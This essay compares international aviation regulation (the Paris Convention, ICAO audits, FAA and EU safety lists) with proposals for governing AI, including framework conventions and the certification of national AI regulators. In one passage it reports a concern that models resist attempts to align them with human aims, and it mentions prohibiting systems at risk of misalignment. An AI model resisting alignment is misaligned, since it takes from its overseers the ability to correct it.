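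Even with full territorial authority, governments would not control the main decisions about AI. Chesterman stresses that private firms decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. He points to the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, in which United Nations members committed themselves to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law but only called on companies to respect human rights.

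### Plans to internationalise aviation

Between the wars, campaigners, many of them British and American, wanted international organisations to control aviation instead of national governments. They expected civil flying to bind countries together through trade, while an international air force kept the peace. The novelist H. G. Wells popularised the idea, and in 1933 The Economist called the case for it "overwhelming", though the magazine distrusted French ambitions. Chesterman discusses these plans in his 2025 review of Waqar Zaidi's history *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, which also covers the later push for international control of atomic energy.

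Support for an international air force peaked during the Second World War. The American Society of International Law discussed the idea in detail in 1944, but enthusiasm had faded by the time the Allied powers met at Dumbarton Oaks a few months later to plan the United Nations. The Soviet delegation raised the idea there, and the compromise was that states would make national forces available to the Security Council under special agreements. The Charter said states should negotiate these agreements "as soon as possible", but no state has ever concluded one.

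Chesterman concludes that the plans for aviation and atomic energy both failed, but that traces of them survived in more modest international oversight. He also notes that many proposals for a global force would have put one country's forces, usually the proposer's own, under an international flag. In aviation, though, the modest oversight came before most of these plans. ICAN had been setting technical rules since 1922. This history suggests that governments will accept common technical standards for a powerful technology long before they give up control of it.

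How far any such history applies to AI depends partly on which cases a writer picks and when the account ends. In *AI Needs You*, which Chesterman reviews in the same essay, Verity Harding takes encouragement from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, British law on in vitro fertilisation and the early internet. Chesterman calls these curious choices, because private interests now drive space exploration and the open internet has also made surveillance easier. Aviation poses the same difficulty, since the Paris Convention looked like a success in 1922, but by 1939 Italy had closed its whole northern frontier to aircraft.

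AI is also harder to define than aircraft were. Chesterman argues that the popular comparison between AI and nuclear energy fails because nuclear energy uses a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials, whereas "AI" is a loose name for something with very wide uses. Aircraft in 1919 were closer to nuclear plants in this respect, since an inspector could tell whether something was an aircraft. Villalobos and Maas complain that proposals for AI institutions often rely on superficial analogies and skip the details of treaty design, which risks copying an institution that does not suit the problem.

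### The case for a framework convention

The Paris Convention's technical annexes, most of which ICAN could amend by vote, may be a more useful model for AI than its rule on sovereignty. Rules on computing go out of date at least as fast as rules on aircraft. Maas's *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* mentions that the United States revised its threshold for a "supercomputer" six times in about a decade. The threshold rose from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million in 2001, more than 400 times as high. A treaty with the 1991 threshold in its main text would soon have covered ordinary computers.

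Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention for AI, a treaty that sets broad duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Such a treaty normally states the system's goals, binds members to its duties at once, and creates a conference of members and a secretariat to carry on the work. Their main argument is political. They fear that one treaty might form around the United States and its allies, focused on model safety, and another around China and developing countries that feel excluded, focused on sharing benefits. Vague shared duties could keep both groups in one system.

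Delay also has an advantage when the technology is changing. Governments can easily control a technology in its early stages, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become hard to control. Legal scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. A framework convention lets governments start early and fill in the details as they learn more. A detailed treaty could leave bad rules in force for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

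Critics doubt that detailed protocols would follow a framework convention in time. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, argues that states choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, so negotiations over any protocol with real obligations will also be slow. The climate convention came into force in 1994, its Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement on climate in 2016. The ozone treaties are the main exception, as the Montreal Protocol came into force within four months of the ozone convention. Governments may also do no more than a framework's vague minimum duties require. Villalobos and Maas take these objections seriously because some dangers from AI may be more immediate than those of climate change, or harder to repair.

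They therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention itself would contain precise duties, and a way to verify them, where states already agree, and would leave only disputed subjects to protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by regulating transport in detail and postponing the question of liability. For AI, the precise part might prohibit highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead or carry a risk of misalignment, meaning they might pursue goals their developers did not intend. The convention would also list protocols that members had to negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and could make market access depend on compliance. It is doubtful that states would agree on the prohibitions. The General Assembly has endorsed "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but governments can support that phrase without accepting any limit on what their companies build.

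A framework convention would also be slower to update than the Paris Convention's annexes were, because a protocol binds only the states that ratify it, whereas ICAN's votes on the annexes bound every member. In the plan from Villalobos and Maas, the closest thing to ICAN's power is a fallback for verification. If states will not accept a detailed system at first, the convention would set up a basic one, which the conference of members could develop, perhaps without a protocol. The United States and China would probably hesitate to let such a conference bind them by majority vote. Governments had already moved away from that arrangement in the Chicago Convention of 1944.

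## Proposals for an AI body modelled on civil aviation

Most writers who propose an AI organisation modelled on aviation have ICAO in mind. ICAO has less power over its members' rules than ICAN had, but it audits how well members supervise aviation, and governments with large air travel markets restrict flights from countries that supervise it badly.

### How ICAO makes rules

ICAO sets out its rules as standards and recommended practices in annexes to the Chicago Convention. States agree to conform to a standard, but only to try to follow a recommended practice. The rules cover subjects as varied as pilot licences, flight recorders and lithium batteries in cargo.

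David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe how ICAO makes a safety rule in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024). ICAO's Council, made up of 36 of the 193 member states, refers a safety problem to a commission of 19 members with 17 specialist panels. A panel drafts the rule and the commission finalises it. The Council can then adopt it by a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes. The rule takes effect four months after adoption unless more than half of the member states object within three months.

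A state can depart from a standard by notifying ICAO of a "difference", but Heffernan and Schwartz think this freedom is more limited than it seems, because other states may eventually refuse to approve the airlines of a country that keeps its own rules.

### From a failed audit to lost routes

By January 2025 ICAO had audited 187 member states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions on eight elements of oversight, including a country's aviation laws, its inspectors' training, its licensing and its follow-up of known problems. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. Anyone can compare countries' scores on ICAO's *USOAP Results* web page.

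Suppose a country has two international airlines. ICAO's auditors find satisfactory answers to 360 of the 600 applicable questions, a score of 60%. They also find that the country's aviation authority has let one airline keep its operating certificate without meeting the minimum requirements, which puts international flights at immediate risk. ICAO calls this a "significant safety concern" and sends the technical details to the aviation authority and every other member state. ICAO does not audit the airlines and cannot stop them from flying.

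Other governments now decide how to respond when a country's aviation oversight is weak. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a foreign airline needs a permit from the Department of Transportation to fly to the United States, and the department first asks the FAA whether the airline's home authority can supervise it. Under the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, American officials rate the home country's oversight on the same eight elements that ICAO uses. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* explains that a country can receive the lower rating, Category 2, for weak laws, too few trained staff or poor inspection procedures.

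If the FAA gives the imagined country a Category 2 rating, the airline that flies to New York can keep its existing flights but cannot add routes. American airlines can no longer sell seats on its flights under their own codes. The other airline cannot start flying to the United States at all. Mexico had a Category 2 rating from May 2021 to September 2023.

The European Union can go further and ban every airline the country certifies, even well-run ones. After a June 2026 update, its ban list included 154 airlines, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). The list included 126 airlines from 16 countries whose authorities the European Commission considered inadequate, and 22 from Russia. The Commission had banned only the remaining six for their own faults.

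The country can hire inspectors, correct the faults and ask ICAO to check the results. But its routes may not come back for years, because the United States and the EU make their own decisions. Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017 but regained the top American rating only in April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Kyrgyzstan got help from foreign experts to resolve a concern that followed an ICAO audit in 2016, but its airlines stayed on the European list until the June 2026 update. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) attributes their removal to progress in the country's oversight.

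ICAO audits powerful states too. The Air Current reported that an ICAO audit of the FAA resulted in no significant safety concern, at a time when American lawmakers were criticising the agency's supervision of Boeing.

### The Microsoft volume

Microsoft, which develops and sells AI and so has an interest in how governments regulate it, commissioned the chapters on ICAO and other institutions after a workshop at its headquarters in October 2023. In its own part of the volume, Microsoft bases national regulation and international agreements on industry standards. It also wants countries' rules to be compatible, which would save money for a company that sells worldwide.

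Heffernan and Schwartz, outside authors writing in a company publication, credit ICAO with great success in safety but much less in trade and security. Governments still negotiate routes bilaterally, and the United States imposes its own passenger screening on foreign airlines. When the Boeing 737 MAX proved unsafe, each country had to ground it separately. ICAO's members agreed on a compromise scheme for carbon emissions, but China and Russia refused to join its voluntary phase, which runs through 2026. This record suggests that an AI body modelled on ICAO would work best on dangers that nearly all governments want to prevent.

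The political scientist Julia Morse compares ICAO with other international bodies in the same volume. She sees ICAO's combination of common standards and outside enforcement as a possible model for AI if governments agree on the risks but expect some states to ignore the rules. Her other example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. The FATF is not based on a treaty and does not punish anyone directly, but foreign banks charge clients from listed countries more and delay their transactions, and governments have responded by improving their compliance.

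Morse warns that this method works only if outsiders have a clear reason to punish. In aviation they do, because a government that keeps out unsafe aircraft protects its own passengers and people on the ground. Governments have a weaker reason with AI, because a country that bans a badly supervised foreign model may still suffer a cyberattack by someone using it abroad, and its own companies lose a useful product.

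### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for applying ICAO's method to AI. The plan would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify that a country's oversight of AI meets agreed standards, an approach called jurisdictional certification. National regulators would continue to deal with companies, as they do in aviation. Two of the co-authors worked at Microsoft, though the plan does not necessarily reflect their employers' views.

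Under the plan, countries with advanced AI industries first set up national regulators and help other countries create similar ones. A group of states then founds the IAIO, which works with these regulators on minimum standards. Before certifying a country, the IAIO checks that it has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them.

Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards require three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to build or release a model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ operations. Companies that train such models would need a second, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects. Regulators would have to adjust the computing threshold as algorithms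 improved.

Participating states enforce the standards through trade restrictions. They ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and they can refuse to export specialised chips, models and other inputs to that country. If a company in an uncertified country trained a model and a carmaker elsewhere used it to design brakes, the carmaker could not sell cars with those brakes in a participating state, even if its own country had a certificate.

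The IAIO could also require each state to put these restrictions into its own law before certifying it. International agreements often go unenforced because each government leaves the cost of punishing offenders to others. Under this rule, the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to agree to lift them. But if one large market left, others could follow. Countries too poor to build a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies.

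Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But the restrictions for AI would be harsher than some of those in aviation, since Mexico's airlines kept their existing American flights. They would also be harder to apply, because a product need not show which model helped to design it, whereas customs officers can see where an aircraft comes from. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, but point to methods of marking digital files and to the forestry industry's tracking of certified wood from one company to the next. Neither method would easily reveal that an engineer had asked a foreign model for advice.

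Trager and colleagues name ICAO, the FATF and the International Maritime Organization as their models, but the pressure on outsiders resembles the original Article 5 of the Paris Convention, which governments had to relax to win more ratifications. If the United States or China had no certificate, the early members of an AI regime would have to cut off their own companies from some of the best models, while the country they were trying to influence might lose little. The first states to ratify the Paris Convention faced the same kind of choice, because they stood to lose regular flights.

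Certification is fairer than Article 5 in one respect, since a country can earn a certificate by improving its oversight, whereas Article 5 depended on membership alone. Trager and colleagues would also give states some time before making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A further concession, based on the amendments to Article 5, could let members trade with an uncertified country under a special agreement that followed the same safety rules.

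### One central body or several

A single organisation for AI would have its own drawbacks. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for these in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

A central body can set consistent rules and influence neighbouring fields. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Where authority is divided, treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged industry to adopt hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases and so became a problem for climate policy. Having many separate bodies also costs more, especially for poor countries and campaign groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

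Central bodies are slow to create and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to produce a 38% cut. A central body also gives companies a single target for lobbying, and its public failure could discredit better proposals. It usually has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because strict rules deter powerful states from joining.

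When there are several bodies, governments can pick the one that suits them, which Cihon and colleagues call forum shopping. Campaigners who found the existing talks on landmines too slow moved to a new forum and got a ban, but rich countries also moved negotiations on intellectual property to bodies that favoured them. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a central body could be better or worse than the present patchwork, depending on how well it was designed. They expected the patchwork to last and recommended watching whether its parts began to coordinate.

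Civil aviation is only partly centralised, so it does not settle the argument for either side. ICAO sets the standards, but governments negotiate routes between themselves, and the United States and the EU do much of the enforcement. Trager and colleagues would allow a similar mixture for AI. A club of friendly countries could start quickly, share sensitive information and adopt stricter rules than those of the worldwide system, but countries outside the club would have less reason to see its rules as legitimate.

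### Can anyone certify that AI is safe?

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, wants a system for governing AI centred on the United Nations. Its paper *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) finds useful lessons in ICAO's common standards and accident investigations, but warns that governments "cannot simply replicate" existing institutions. It argues that AI generates new content, acts with some autonomy, keeps changing and spreads into every field, so its effects travel further and are harder to assign to one regulator. AI also changes from month to month, while international negotiations take years.

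ICAN updated most of its annexes by vote without waiting for ratification, so the speed of AI development alone is a weak objection to an aviation model. The lack of reliable tests for AI is a more serious one. An airworthiness certificate shows that an aircraft has met known technical requirements. The World Internet Conference notes that developers still poorly understand why models make things up or resist attempts to align them with human aims, and that the tools for measuring risk are immature. Some abilities also appear suddenly as models grow, so a test of one model may be a poor guide to its successor.

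Trager and colleagues reply that some useful standards need little knowledge of how the most advanced models work. For example, a regulator can test whether a model gives instructions for terrorism without knowing how its developer trained it. Their plan also includes examining countries' oversight, much of which consists of laws, staff and security. Morse adds that governments have adopted 13 treaties and protocols against particular kinds of terrorism without agreeing on how to define terrorism.

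These replies show that governments could begin before they know how to measure a model's safety, but not that a certificate would mean much. When ICAO's auditors check whether a country's inspectors do their job, detailed technical rules already specify what those inspectors should look for. An AI regulator could be well staffed and independent, pass its audit, and still license a dangerous model because nobody had a good test for the danger.

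### Military use and rivalry

The certification plan leaves out AI that a state builds under its own authority for military or intelligence purposes. The aviation treaties also treat military aircraft separately, but military status is easier to establish for an aircraft than for a model, because the same model can write commercial software and plan an attack. A government could also take over a project that was about to fail its civilian checks, and so exempt it from certification.

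Trager and colleagues answer that private companies do most of the advanced work, so the serious risks are likely to appear in civilian AI first. They expect military agreements to take longer and think civilian rules could be a trial for them. Morse also advises governments to postpone military AI and start where they broadly agree, such as on preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons. Both are reasonable starting points, but they leave a large exemption for the states with the most capable systems.

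Rivalry between those states is harder to plan for. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have had largely common interests in civil aviation and in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. Their interests in AI differ more. A government might use inspections to learn a rival's technical secrets, and the rival would try to prevent this.

The plan reduces this danger by leaving inspections of the leading companies to their own governments. The IAIO could also limit which of its staff see sensitive information, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with intelligence about nuclear programmes. Trager and colleagues add that powerful states share an interest in avoiding catastrophes and in keeping dangerous abilities from smaller groups. But if the IAIO never inspects the leading companies itself, its certificates for the countries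 that host them depend largely on trust in those countries' regulators.

Aviation offers little evidence about what would happen if a leading state failed to meet international standards. The EU's ban on 22 Russian airlines shows that large countries can lose access, but most of the pressure in aviation comes from rich markets and falls on countries that depend on those markets more than the reverse. Similar pressure over AI would probably work well on a small country with a growing AI industry, but it might have little effect on the United States or China.

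### What governments have built

The World Internet Conference surveyed existing institutions in November 2025 and listed many declarations and national strategies, but no organisation that certified countries' oversight of AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights was the first binding international treaty on AI. The UN General Assembly had agreed the terms for an independent scientific panel and a global dialogue between governments. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The table compares these, and two less formal arrangements, with the parts of the aviation system.

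| | Position in late 2025 | Aviation function it has | Aviation functions it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | General legal duties for states | Technical annexes, ICAO-style audits, trade restrictions |
| UN panel and dialogue | Terms agreed by the General Assembly | Expert advice and a forum for governments | Power to set standards, audits, enforcement |
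| World AI Cooperation Organization | Chinese proposal | None in operation | Standards, audits and enforcement |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Joint tests of advanced models | Technical cooperation between national bodies | Binding standards and audits of states |
| G7 code of conduct for AI developers | Voluntary code | Something like recommended practices | Duties for states, audits, enforcement |

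The UN panel is more like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than ICAO, since its work is to assess evidence. Monitoring was most advanced for the G7 code. According to Microsoft, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began in 2024 to develop a way to track whether companies that adopted the code were applying it. This monitoring would cover companies, whereas an ICAO audit examines a government.

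International summits on military AI since 2023 have produced calls to action and a "blueprint", but no binding rules. Market access is the other large gap. The EU's AI Act can keep a product off the European market, but it applies to products and suppliers and does not rate another country's regulators. American controls on chip exports put pressure on whole countries, but the United States sets the conditions itself, and no international standard sets out how a country can regain access to the chips.
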